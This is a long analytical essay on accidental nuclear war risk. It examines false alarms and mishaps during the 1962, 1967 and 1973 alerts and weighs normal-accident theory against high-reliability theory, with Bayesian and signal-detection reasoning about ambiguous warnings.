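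No false alarm occurred at Malmstrom, and nobody is known to have tried to launch anything. The crews had removed a safeguard against a rogue or confused operator, and for some weeks its absence didn't matter. Removing it added little to the missile force. Norris counts 182 intercontinental missiles ready for use at the peak on 3 November, up from 132 on 22 October. Only eight of them were Minutemen, fewer than the nine missiles that SAC improvised from test and training launchers at Vandenberg.

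The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, had agreed not to put the alliance on alert, to avoid provoking Moscow. Several subordinate commanders still raised the alert at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. The head of Britain's Bomber Command extended an exercise already under way and later had his nuclear forces ready to launch within 15 minutes. Neither Macmillan nor his defence minister had authorised this. Soviet intelligence could easily have mistaken these separate decisions for a coordinated plan.

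### The U-2 over Siberia

During the night of 26 October, a U-2 pilot took off from Alaska for the North Pole on a mission unconnected with Cuba. Because of the crisis, U-2 pilots were under orders to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace. Near the pole he could check his position only by sighting stars with a sextant, and the northern lights spoiled his readings. Without knowing where he was, he couldn't reliably keep that distance, and by 27 October he was over the Chukotka Peninsula, at the eastern end of Siberia.

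Soviet MiG fighters took off with orders to shoot him down. He reached his command post by radio and got instructions to fly due east. He ran out of fuel while still over Siberia and began to glide. American F-102A fighters took off to escort him home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace. They carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which each pilot could have fired at his own discretion.

The pilot glided back to Alaska, and the American and Soviet fighters did not meet. Luck mattered more than any safeguard, since the outcome depended on how far the U-2 could glide and how soon the MiGs turned back. It isn't clear what Soviet commanders thought the aircraft was doing. Their order to shoot it down is consistent with seeing it as another spy flight, but also with fearing that the Americans were taking a last look before bombing. That suspicion would have been especially dangerous that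 day, when a Soviet missile crew also shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

The Air Force had received warnings about Arctic navigation. Another U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace in August. On 23 August, the crew of a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons had made a 20-degree navigational error and come within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island. The Air Force decided to move the bombers to a less provocative route but hadn't issued the orders by October, so B-52s flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis.

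### The submarine B-59

That evening the US Navy forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba. It was one of four that had left the Soviet Arctic coast on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002) point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Navy did not know about the torpedoes. American ships dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal a submarine to surface. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet crews were also coping with extreme temperatures and broken equipment. B-59 had drained its batteries and had to surface to recharge them.

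Accounts conflict over what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next. One version circulated at a 2002 conference in Havana. According to *Papers*, a Lawrence Journal-World news report on the conference, the submarine was still underwater when Savitsky, unable to reach the general staff, ordered an officer to assemble the nuclear torpedo and prepare it for firing. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard, told him that the condition for using it, a ruptured hull, had not been met. Savitsky reversed the order, and the submarine then surfaced.

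Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, saw the American ships and aircraft, and thought war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but couldn't get down the narrow stairway quickly because the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

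Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident once, in 1997, and left out both the torpedo and his own part. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights, and more than 300 cannon shells fired near the submarine. He said Savitsky was so dazzled that he "physically could not give any orders". He added that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or past it.

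Of these men, only Arkhipov was on the conning tower, and he had a motive to play the story down. He regarded its publication as part of a plot to "denigrate and defame" Soviet commanders. Ketov was on a different submarine. Vadim Orlov, whose recollections first made the story public, led B-59's radio intercept team. He and two shipmates who later supported his account did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. Savitsky had died by 1997. A draft report that the submarine commanders wrote in December 1962 doesn't mention an incident on B-59, which the Archive takes as a sign that they meant to hide it. The same draft claims that the Americans fired a torpedo at another of the submarines and missed, so the commanders were willing to report alarming events, at least when the Americans were to blame.

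US Navy deck logs confirm the pursuit, the practice depth charges and the surfacing on 27 October. It seems likely that Savitsky called for the torpedo in a moment of panic and that Arkhipov helped to stop him, because several men who served in the brigade said so independently of Arkhipov's guarded version. The timing and the words remain uncertain. In popular accounts, and on Arms Control Wonk, three officers voted on whether to fire and Arkhipov cast the veto. Neither Arkhipov's account nor Ketov's includes a vote, and Ketov's gives much of the credit to a man who was stuck in a stairway.

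### The missile from Cuba

The next morning, a radar that had been on warning duty for four days produced the clearest case of a false missile alarm during an acute crisis.

Until October 1962 all the American missile-warning radars faced north, because nobody had expected an attack from the south. Once the missiles appeared in Cuba, SAC needed warning of a launch there so that its bombers could take off before they were hit. The Air Force improvised a system code-named Falling Leaves. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012), a blog article useful for its long extracts from Sagan's book, explains how it worked. The most capable of the system's three radars, at Moorestown, New Jersey, began monitoring Cuba on 24 October. The other two, at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, were meant to provide overlapping coverage so that operators could check one radar against another. Laredo was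 not ready until 28 October, and Thomasville, according to McMullen and colleagues, began operating in the early hours of 30 October.

Even if complete, the system would have been weaker than the two-sensor confirmation of later years, because all three sensors were radars and whatever fooled one might fool the others. Laredo had undertrained contractors and no quick way to test whether its radar was working. Thomasville was out of action for more than 16 per cent of the emergency. In its first days, a classified message from headquarters could take over two hours to arrive, while missiles from Cuba would take about five minutes or less to land.

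The first scare came on the afternoon of 26 October, when the Air Force launched a Titan II missile from Florida on a routine test without telling the radar operators at Moorestown. The missile appeared on their screens, and it took them a few tense minutes to establish that it was heading southeast, away from the country. The Pentagon had already cancelled the Thor flight because Florida launches might alarm Soviet and Cuban forces, but apparently nobody had considered that they might also alarm the Americans. A colonel flew to Florida to explain the problem, and from then on the test range announced its launches to the radar sites. Sagan credits the Air Force with learning quickly, and there seem to have been no more alarms from test missiles.

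On 28 October, two days after fixing one source of confusion, the operators at Moorestown encountered another. Shortly before nine in the morning, a satellite came over the horizon while someone there was running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba. The operators could easily have explained either event alone, but the two together confused them. They reported to NORAD by voice line that an attack appeared to be under way and that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

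Two checks that should have caught the error were missing. The overlapping radars were not operating, and the facility that normally told Moorestown when satellites would pass overhead had been assigned other work for the duration of the crisis. NORAD therefore had a report from only one site, which gave a precise time and place, and a few minutes at most to assess it.

The report was also believable. Norris cites the Soviet commander of the missile troops in Cuba, who said that six to eight missiles were operational that day. Tampa was well within their range, and MacDill Air Force Base was an obvious target there. American plans for an invasion of Cuba called for action on 28 October if Khrushchev did not reply favourably, so a Soviet commander might have had a reason to fire first. However, American officials, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, believed that the nuclear warheads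 for the missiles had not yet reached Cuba. Dozens had in fact arrived early in the month, but the officials' mistake would have made a nuclear attack on Florida seem less likely.

Operators alerted all of NORAD, but 9:02 passed with no report of an explosion at Tampa. Staff at Moorestown explained what had gone wrong before anyone had taken an irreversible step.

In November 1979, officers exposed the simulated attack by comparing their displays with data from working satellites and radars. Officers in October 1962 had no such data, so the alarm ended only because the predicted explosion did not happen. Waiting for the explosion is a reliable test if commanders can safely wait and can still contact the predicted target. Both conditions held on 28 October. The wait was very short, and one missile off Tampa could not have destroyed the American forces, so nobody was under pressure to fire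 before it landed. Waiting would have been harder if the report had been of fifty missiles heading for SAC's bases. It would also have been harder if the telephone line to Florida had broken, since SAC had treated a line failure eleven months earlier as a possible sign of attack.

At 5:26 that afternoon, the Laredo radar, which had only just begun operating, produced another false alarm. Its crew mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia and reported them to NORAD by voice. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it trusted more, and Moorestown did not contradict the report. The second radar had thus given NORAD a new source of false alarms before it provided a useful way to check them. By the time NORAD's commander heard, nothing had exploded, and the warning was "given low credence".

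The evidence for these alarms is good, though it was nearly lost. Sagan found them in log books and unit histories and by interviewing people who had worked on Falling Leaves. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation took the details of both 28 October alarms from his book. The official after-action reports recorded no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same system in any future crisis. McMullen and colleagues, writing soon after the events, describe the modification of the Thomasville radar but also mention no false alarm. There may have been other false alarms. A reader who commented on Kelly's article said he had been an operator at Thomasville and remembered a false launch there, which the crew quickly recognised. His recollection is unchecked and proves little, but the lack of an official record is only weak evidence against it.

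Khrushchev agreed that same day to withdraw the missiles, but SAC was still at DEFCON 2 when a different kind of false warning arrived on 2 November. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA, was to signal an imminent attack by telephoning twice, a minute apart, and only breathing into the receiver. The CIA received that signal, not knowing that the Soviet authorities had arrested him on 22 October. It is still unknown whether he had told them what the calls meant or only how to make them.

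### Okinawa and the exploding satellite

In 2015 a former airman, John Bordne, told an audience at the United Nations that crews on Okinawa had received a mistaken order to launch nuclear cruise missiles on 28 October 1962. In his account the codes were valid, but Captain William Bassett thought it odd to receive a launch order when forces had not gone to DEFCON 1. He delayed and asked for confirmation, and the order was withdrawn. The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) called the presentation "a powerful case".

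The missiles in Bordne's account existed, and Norris includes 16 Mace cruise missiles among the Pacific weapons in the American war plan. The rest of the account depends mainly on Bordne's memory more than fifty years later, and Bassett had died before the story became public. Other men who had served with the missile units on Okinawa said that no such order came and that the procedures would not have worked as Bordne described. A valid launch order sent in error to several crews would have been among the worst failures of the Cold War, and one would expect an investigation to have left some trace, but no document confirming the order is publicly known. Missing records can't settle the question, because the after-action reports also left out the Moorestown incident, which is supported by log entries and several witnesses. Until similar evidence emerges for Okinawa, it remains an allegation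 and shouldn't be counted with the established cases.

On 24 October a Soviet spacecraft exploded shortly after reaching orbit, and American tracking stations received notice of the debris on 31 October. Bernard Lovell, director of Britain's Jodrell Bank observatory, wrote in 1968 that the explosion led the United States to believe a massive missile attack was coming. His claim is hard to assess because it rests on his own remark, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reported that NORAD's command post logs for those dates were still classified.

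### Which faults the crisis caused

The crisis caused some of these mishaps, which are therefore evidence about the effects of putting forces on alert. Others would have happened anyway, and it was bad luck that they coincided with the crisis.

| Mishap | Would it have happened without the crisis? |
|---|---|
| Klaxon at Volk Field | Not in this form. The bear needed no crisis, but the alert had put armed fighters at a makeshift base and ruled out drills |
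| Atlas launch | Yes. It was on the schedule |
| Titan II scare | The launch, yes. The alarm, no, because Moorestown would not have been watching for missiles from Cuba |
| Malmstrom | No. Haste removed the safeguard |
| Stray U-2 | Yes, though on a normal day fewer people would have feared what it meant |
| B-59 | No. The blockade brought the ships and the submarine together |
| Moorestown and Laredo | No. Both radars were doing an improvised job |

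Only the Atlas launch and the U-2's navigation error were coincidental, and even they mattered because of the crisis around them. In the other cases, as the next section discusses, an alert meant to make the forces safer or readier had changed an arrangement that people relied on. At Moorestown, test tapes were routine and satellites came over the horizon several times a day. But the crisis had turned the radar towards Cuba, ended its advance notice of passing satellites, and connected its confused operators to a command waiting for a missile from that direction.

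## How a military alert creates new ways for accidents to happen

Governments raise alert levels so that a surprise attack would achieve less. A bomber that has moved to another airfield, or is already flying, can't be destroyed on its home runway. But raising readiness also creates new ways for accidents to happen, as the mishaps of October 1962 show.

An alert could add several ways to start a war by mistake and still be the right decision if the other side was seriously considering an attack. If the other side had no such plan, the alert would add accident risks with no attack to prevent, but leaders in a crisis usually don't know which situation they are in.

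### What changes on alert

Nuclear forces have to prevent unauthorised launches and carry out authorised ones. *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner, 1986) discusses these as negative control and positive control. Negative control dominates in peacetime. In a crisis it becomes a weakness, because an enemy who destroyed the central command could leave the forces waiting for orders that never came. An alert therefore shifts the balance towards positive control.

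Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's description of the same conflict. Political leaders wanted forces that could always strike at a moment's notice and would never have a serious accident.

Commanders plan part of the shift to alert in advance, but Steinbruner argued that nobody can direct all of it, because the procedures are too complex and too widely scattered. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Navy hunted Soviet submarines under its own rules, and the committee managing the crisis for Kennedy did not know in advance. In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert to persuade Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War, according to Sagan and Suri in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*. Officers resisted or ignored some of his orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, in ways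 that suited their own commands.

Crews also handle weapons more during an alert. They load them, move them between sites and fly with them, and something can go wrong each time. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) cites a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. The list isn't limited to alerts, so it shows only that handling these weapons was risky.

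Haste during an alert can put unfinished equipment into use and lead people to break safety rules. The radars watching Cuba began work before the system was complete, and technicians at Malmstrom skipped safety checks to get missiles ready sooner. The alert had made delay seem more dangerous to the technicians than a skipped check.

An alert also makes delegated authority to launch more dangerous. Successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional permission to use nuclear weapons, and Blair writes that Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked the letters Eisenhower had signed granting it. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC in October 1962, believed he could send the launch order himself if his lines to the President failed. This arrangement was meant for an attack that destroyed Washington, but a communications fault like the one of November 1961 could look the same from SAC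 headquarters. This authority existed in peacetime too, but at DEFCON 2 more weapons were ready to fire and a dead line was more likely to be mistaken for an attack. Blair adds that the country came closer to a strike ordered by Power than anyone realised, though his review describes no incident that shows this.

Tiredness probably matters as well, although the evidence is thinner. SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 for four weeks, and the captain of B-59 had been at sea almost as long when he reportedly called for his torpedo. Boredom causes trouble too. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation repeats a story from 1971 about a missile crew who recorded a launch message and played it to their relief crew as a joke. The new crew could not normally have launched without outside confirmation, but on a tense night they would have had less reason to suspect a joke.

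Finally, an alert doesn't automatically stop work already scheduled, such as the test launch at Vandenberg, because orders to raise readiness only add tasks.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of researchers disagree about whether good management can overcome such risks. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory from his study of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

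Perrow expected a serious accident sooner or later in any system that combined interactive complexity with tight coupling, however good its management. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that these effects spread too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex, but there is usually time to correct a mistake in one department. A dam can fail very quickly, but engineers understand most of the ways it might. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they come from the system's structure, though they may still be rare. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow described the nuclear industry's new training and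 improved equipment as "useful, if minor, steps".

High-reliability theory comes from a few studies of organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology safely. According to Understanding Society, these organisations had leaders who put safety first, backup channels for communication and decisions, and a practice of giving people close to a problem the authority to act. They trained constantly and learned from near misses. In Sagan's summary, the theory's main assumption is that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

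High-reliability theory implies that an alert should make accidents less likely, because crews are vigilant, senior officers are watching and every backup is staffed. Perrow's theory implies the opposite, because an alert connects units that have never worked together and removes the spare time in which people notice mistakes.

No alert has caused an accidental nuclear war, but that fits both theories, since Perrow's also allows accidents to be rare. Sagan therefore studied near misses and asked what had kept them from leading to war. American forces were a hard test for the pessimistic theory because they were highly professional and under strong civilian control, as Sagan notes in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. If problems appeared in the United States, he expected worse ones in other countries.

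Some of his findings, such as the test range's quick response to the Titan II scare, support high-reliability theory, but more of them support Perrow. The backup radars were unavailable during the Moorestown alarm, one of them then raised another false alarm, and the official reports mentioned neither problem. Seventeen years later, NORAD again mistook a simulation for a possible attack.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. He also conceded that the commands had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", and he blamed their failures on the limits of organisations in general, not on incompetence. His evidence about learning is the most persuasive, because an organisation that leaves an error out of its report can't learn much from that error. But a list of mishaps can't show how likely any of them was to end in war.

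Carroll (2015) and his co-authors argue that the two schools talked past each other because they had not distinguished reliability from safety. A system is reliable if it does what it is meant to do and safe if it avoids serious harm. The crew at Vandenberg were reliable when they launched their missile on schedule, but doing so during a nuclear crisis was dangerous. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the findings about high-reliability organisations apply well to complex, high-risk systems.

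Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on safety, is more hopeful than Perrow about design. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, she credits simple mechanical devices and strict procedures with preventing accidental nuclear detonations. But a bomb is much simpler to make safe than a worldwide alert.

### The bomber near Thule

The theories differ most on backups, and an accident in Greenland shows why. In late 1958, SAC kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock for three months, on a route from Maine over Canada and Greenland, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) dates the regular 24-hour flights to 1961. The flights were meant to keep some bombers safe from a surprise attack on the airfields.

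A bomber crew near the Thule warning radar in Greenland could also tell SAC whether the base was still there if SAC lost contact with it, as a crew had in November 1961.

According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, NORAD had three links to Thule by 1968: direct radio, radio relayed through the B-52, and a bomb alarm. The alarm used a sensor to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. At the command posts, a red light meant the sensor had detected a flash, and a yellow light meant it had failed or lost contact.

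On 21 January 1968, fire broke out aboard the B-52. The pilot prepared to land at Thule, but the crew had to bail out before anyone could tell SAC. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and spread plutonium around the wreck, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The Foundation says that designers could not then guarantee that a bomb's conventional explosives would never set off a nuclear explosion by accident. A nuclear explosion close to the base would have silenced the radio and turned the bomb alarm red, and the relay aircraft would already have been gone, so all three links would have indicated an attack. Officials in Washington would have struggled to guess the real cause, because the route map the President had approved showed no bomber near Thule.

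The bomber reduced the value of having three separate links, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If each link gives a false sign of destruction on one day in a thousand, and the links fail independently, all three will do so together on one day in a billion. If a bomber accident that could produce all three signs happens on one day in 100,000, the false agreement becomes about ten thousand times more likely, and almost all of that risk comes from the aircraft meant to provide a check. Arms Control Wonk (2009) connects the Thule radar with what Sagan calls the "problem of redundancy problem".

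After a nuclear explosion at Thule, officers would have had some evidence against an attack, because warning radars in Alaska and England would presumably have shown nothing unusual. But the bomb alarm was less reliable than it seemed. During the power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, circuit errors made two alarms show red when they should have shown yellow. The command centre of the federal Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, although the military apparently did not.

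The United States ended the airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. High-reliability theorists could reasonably count this as learning, but it was slow, because the flights had already had several accidents involving nuclear weapons.

### October 1973 and the klaxon at Kincheloe

The American alert of October 1973 is a test case from outside the Cuban crisis. In the early hours of 25 October, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered DEFCON 3 to discourage Soviet intervention in the Arab–Israeli war. Burr (2009) writes that Nixon, then in the middle of the Watergate scandal, was apparently indisposed and may have played no part in the decision.

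Kissinger had expected the alert to stay out of the news, but word spread from military units to reporters almost immediately, and *The New York Times* was soon explaining what a DEFCON was. Steinbruner thought this showed how little the people who ordered the alert understood it. The alert involved a lot of visible activity. Smithsonian Magazine mentions that blast doors were closed at Cheyenne Mountain and that bomber and missile bases were put on short notice. The National Security Archive reports that 99.5 per cent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert.

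That day, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm system for the whole base. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the duty officer recognised the false alarm and recalled the crews before any bomber took off.

Kincheloe is weaker evidence about alerts than it first appears. Mechanics could have made the same mistake on any day, and SAC crews also started their engines in June 1980, when there was no acute crisis. So the alert did not cause the fault, and it probably did not cause the crews' response. It mattered because the Soviet Union had reason to watch for signs that the United States was preparing to fight, such as a base full of bombers with their engines running.

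There is also a good case that alerts make people safer. They bring senior leaders into decisions that junior officers would otherwise make alone, and they remind everyone that a mistake could be fatal. In 1962 NATO's commander declined to put the alliance on alert, and the Pentagon cancelled a test launch over Cuba. Neither would have had the same reason for caution in a quieter month. Steinbruner thought alerts were very hard to control, but he conceded that the lapses of 1962 and 1973 had no major harmful effect on either crisis and thought they might even have helped to resolve both.

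Senior attention does help, but only where senior people are looking, and in October 1962 nobody in Washington was watching Vandenberg.

No alert has led to nuclear use, which is also reassuring, but there have been too few worldwide alerts to show that the risk was low. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes many crises in the 1950s and early 1960s in which American leaders raised the readiness of their forces. Worldwide alerts were much rarer. Disaster-Wise (2014) lists three that national leaders ordered, in May 1960, October 1962 and October 1973. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear use, all three would still have ended without it about half the time. Steinbruner added that in 1962 neither side had fully developed its command system, so that year's crisis was an uncertain guide to later ones.

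### When two alerts act as one

An alert can also cause trouble through the other side's response to it. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken argues that American and Soviet forces had in some respects combined into "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side's satellites and listening posts monitored the other's forces and sent reports to commanders, who might respond with precautions that the other side would then take as a warning.

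The imagined sequence below shows how this could happen.

| Move | Why one side makes it | What the other side detects |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile submarines leave port | An attack could destroy them there | More missiles within minutes of American cities |
| American bombers spread out to more airfields | The submarines could destroy them at their bases | Armed bombers on the move |
| Soviet commanders prepare their land-based missiles | The bombers may be about to attack | A burst of radio traffic to the missile fields |
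| American command aircraft take off | Somebody must survive to give orders | Leaders getting ready to direct a war |
| A faulty klaxon makes bomber crews start their engines | Nobody intended it | Bombers apparently about to take off |

Nobody in this sequence wants war, and nobody makes a mistake until the klaxon sounds. But each side treats the other's latest move as new evidence of hostile intentions, even though it may have provoked that move itself. By then the klaxon looks like the next step in a plan, though on a quiet day it would have been an odd event at one base.

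Whether the exchange dies out depends on how large each response is compared with the move before it. If each response is half as large, a first move of size 8 leads to responses of 4, 2 and 1. If each is one and a half times as large, it leads to 12, 18 and 27. In these terms, Bracken argues that a full alert makes the responses larger, because reports flood into headquarters and the alert itself removes some of the checks that normally slow people down.

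Bracken gives an example from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. SAC raised the alert at several bomber bases, and eventually moved aircraft elsewhere, to show Moscow that it had noticed. The submarines soon returned to their usual areas. Bracken suggests that such exchanges stay small in peacetime partly because each side can see that most of the other's forces remain inactive. He accepts that a single technical failure is very unlikely to cause a war in peacetime, and is more worried about several faults or coincidences happening together while both sides are on alert.

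Bracken's example of an exchange that grew is 1914, when one European army mobilised and prompted others to do the same. Odom made the same comparison while working for Carter. According to The New York Review of Books, he told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that the more he considered how American forces were organised, "the more it reminded me of 1914".

The comparison with 1914 shows how precautions can prompt further precautions, but it has limits. Military planners in 1914 assumed that mobilisation meant war, whereas American leaders in 1962 and 1973 used alerts to put pressure on Moscow without fighting, and later lowered them. There was no full exchange of alerts in 1973, which Steinbruner described as a one-sided crisis as far as nuclear weapons were concerned. The Soviet response to a NATO exercise in November 1983 may be a closer match, but historians disagree about how serious it was.

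More nuclear-armed countries would make the problem harder, because a precaution aimed at one rival could alarm another. Bracken's later Nautilus Institute paper, *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, treats the command systems of several nuclear states as parts of one global system.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The available records don't allow a fair comparison of mishaps during alerts and during ordinary weeks, which would be the most direct test of whether alerts make accidents more likely. Historians have studied October 1962 much more closely than quieter months, and until June 1980 nobody recorded how often NORAD's computers or communications links produced false data.

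If SAC flies three times as many armed bombers during an alert, it should expect about three times as many accidents even if every flight is as safe as before. A higher accident count alone therefore would not support Perrow's theory. Accidents rising faster than activity would support it, especially if they involved combinations of failures that could not have occurred before the alert. A falling accident rate per flight would support high-reliability theory.

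It would also help to know what stopped each mishap. At Kincheloe the duty officer did his job, as high-reliability theory would predict, while the U-2 over Siberia got home largely by luck. A complete set of cases would show which was more common, but the known cases are too few, and too many of them come from one researcher's search.

Testing Bracken's argument requires Soviet records, which might show whether anyone detected the bombers at Kincheloe on 25 October 1973 and how Soviet commanders responded. If they raised their own readiness because of the bombers, that would be a documented case of one side treating the other's accident as a warning. Detection without any response would mean the two forces were less closely connected than Bracken feared.

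## How political tension changes the reading of an ambiguous warning

A Soviet officer who detected the bombers at Kincheloe would have interpreted them partly according to what he already believed about American intentions. Political tension affects such judgements in several ways, and not all of them are mistakes.

### One alarm, two conclusions

Bayes' rule describes how much evidence should change a belief. It starts from a prior, which here is the probability someone assigns to an attack before the warning arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. For example, a probability of 1 in 4 means odds of 1 to 3.

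Odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the alarm during a real attack divided by the chance of getting it on a day without an attack.

A hypothetical warning system that detects a real attack with a probability of 0.99 and gives a grave false alarm on one day in 500 has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.002, or 495. An alarm always multiplies the odds of an attack by about 500, so the resulting odds depend on the odds before the alarm.

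| | Quiet day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for that day | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Odds before the alarm | 1 to 9,999,999 | 1 to 999 |
| Odds after the alarm | about 1 to 20,000 | about 1 to 2 |
| Probability of attack | about 1 in 20,000 | about 33 per cent |

The alarm is identical in both columns. Counting days gives the same answer. In a million crisis days like these, attacks would come on 1,000, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise 1,998 false alarms on the other 999,000 days, so about one alarm in three would be real. On quiet days there would be about 20,000 false alarms for every real one.

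An officer who dismisses an alarm one week and takes the same alarm very seriously the next may therefore be reasoning correctly both times. The weak point is the prior, because there is no record of past nuclear attacks from which to estimate it. The same alarm means an 83 per cent chance of attack if the crisis prior is 1 in 100, but about 5 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000, and sensible people could make either guess.

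The likelihood ratio can change as well. If hurried work and improvised equipment triple the rate of false alarms, as could easily have happened in October 1962, the crisis figure falls from 33 per cent to 14. Officers on alert thus have a reason to trust alarms less, but only if they know that the equipment has become less reliable. (A system with fewer false alarms has the opposite effect, and makes each one more convincing.)

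A second sensor helps more. Suppose the radars also detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and they are working but show nothing. That result divides the odds of an attack by about 100, which lowers the probability from 33 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. This is why comparing the display with the sensors worked so well in November 1979, although in a crisis the remaining probability would still have been five times the prior.

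### Beliefs, thresholds and perceptions

Besides raising an officer's prior estimate that an attack is coming, tension can lower the threshold for acting, because missing a real attack seems worse. It can also distort perception, so that people see the attack they expect. These effects are easy to confuse because they all make an officer more likely to act.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly to understand radar operators, explains the threshold. A faint echo may come from a missile or from random noise, so an operator has to choose how strong an echo must be before he reports it. Suppose that noise produces readings that average 0 and missiles produce readings that average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An operator who reports everything above 1 will catch 84 per cent of missiles and mistake 16 per cent of noise readings for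 missiles. If he lowers the cutoff to 0.5 on the same radar, he will catch 93 per cent of missiles but mistake 31 per cent of noise readings for them.

Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should act when the probability of an attack is greater than F ÷ (F + M), where F is the harm from acting on a false alarm and M is the harm from ignoring a real attack. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If ignoring a real attack seems nine times worse, the threshold drops to 10 per cent, and an alarm that means a 33 per cent chance of attack is then enough to justify acting.

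Whether a low threshold makes sense depends on the action. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm if the warning is false, so SAC could reasonably do it on weak evidence. Firing missiles at a country that hasn't attacked is about the worst mistake anyone could make. The threshold also depends on whether a country's forces would survive an attack. A government that expects to lose its missiles in their silos has more to fear from waiting than one with submarines safe at sea.

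In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the classic account of distorted perception, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that they have to, because most evidence about other governments is ambiguous. A scientist who dropped a good theory at the first odd reading would make no progress. People go wrong when they don't notice how much a belief shaped their interpretation, and then treat that interpretation as new support for the belief. Jervis also thought that people see other governments as more centralised and deliberate than they are, and so mistake accidents and coincidences for parts of a plan.

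One way to tell these effects apart is to look at what people disagree about. Two officers with different priors can agree that the screen shows one faint object but disagree about what it is. If their thresholds for acting differ, they can agree even on the probability of an attack and still disagree about what to do. If fear has distorted someone's perception, they will disagree about what is on the screen, as apparently happened aboard the American cruiser Vincennes before it shot down an airliner in 1988. This distortion is an error even when the fear is justified, because the prior in Bayes' rule already accounts for that fear, and letting it also change how someone reads the evidence counts it twice.

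### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, interference hit all three northern missile-warning radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England, at once, and officers took it for deliberate jamming. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, explain that commanders regarded full-scale jamming of such radars as a potential act of war. The month was tense, with the United States fighting in Vietnam and the Middle East two weeks from war, but there was no acute crisis between the superpowers.

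An enormous burst of radio waves from the sun caused the interference. Nobody measured the burst at the radars' frequency of 440 megahertz, but an observatory in Massachusetts recorded an unprecedented burst at 606 megahertz. The sun hardly sets that far north in late May, and it was low enough in the sky for all three radars to pick up the burst.

NORAD learned this quickly because the Air Force had recently begun forecasting solar storms. Its forecast centre had opened in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and had since moved into Cheyenne Mountain to be near the people making decisions. By 23 May, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), observers already thought that a large group of sunspots was likely to produce a major flare. National Geographic reports that the team at NORAD identified the sun as the cause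 after about ten minutes. (The magazine blames charged particles, but those take longer to arrive. The radio burst travelled at the speed of light.)

Jamming was a reasonable suspicion until the forecasters offered another explanation. A fault was possible, since NORAD had accepted a major upgrade of the radar system only eight days earlier, but it was a poor explanation for simultaneous trouble at three distant sites. A solar flare explained the trouble as well as jamming did, and observatories had seen the flare directly. The agreement among the radars was weak evidence because one cause had affected them all.

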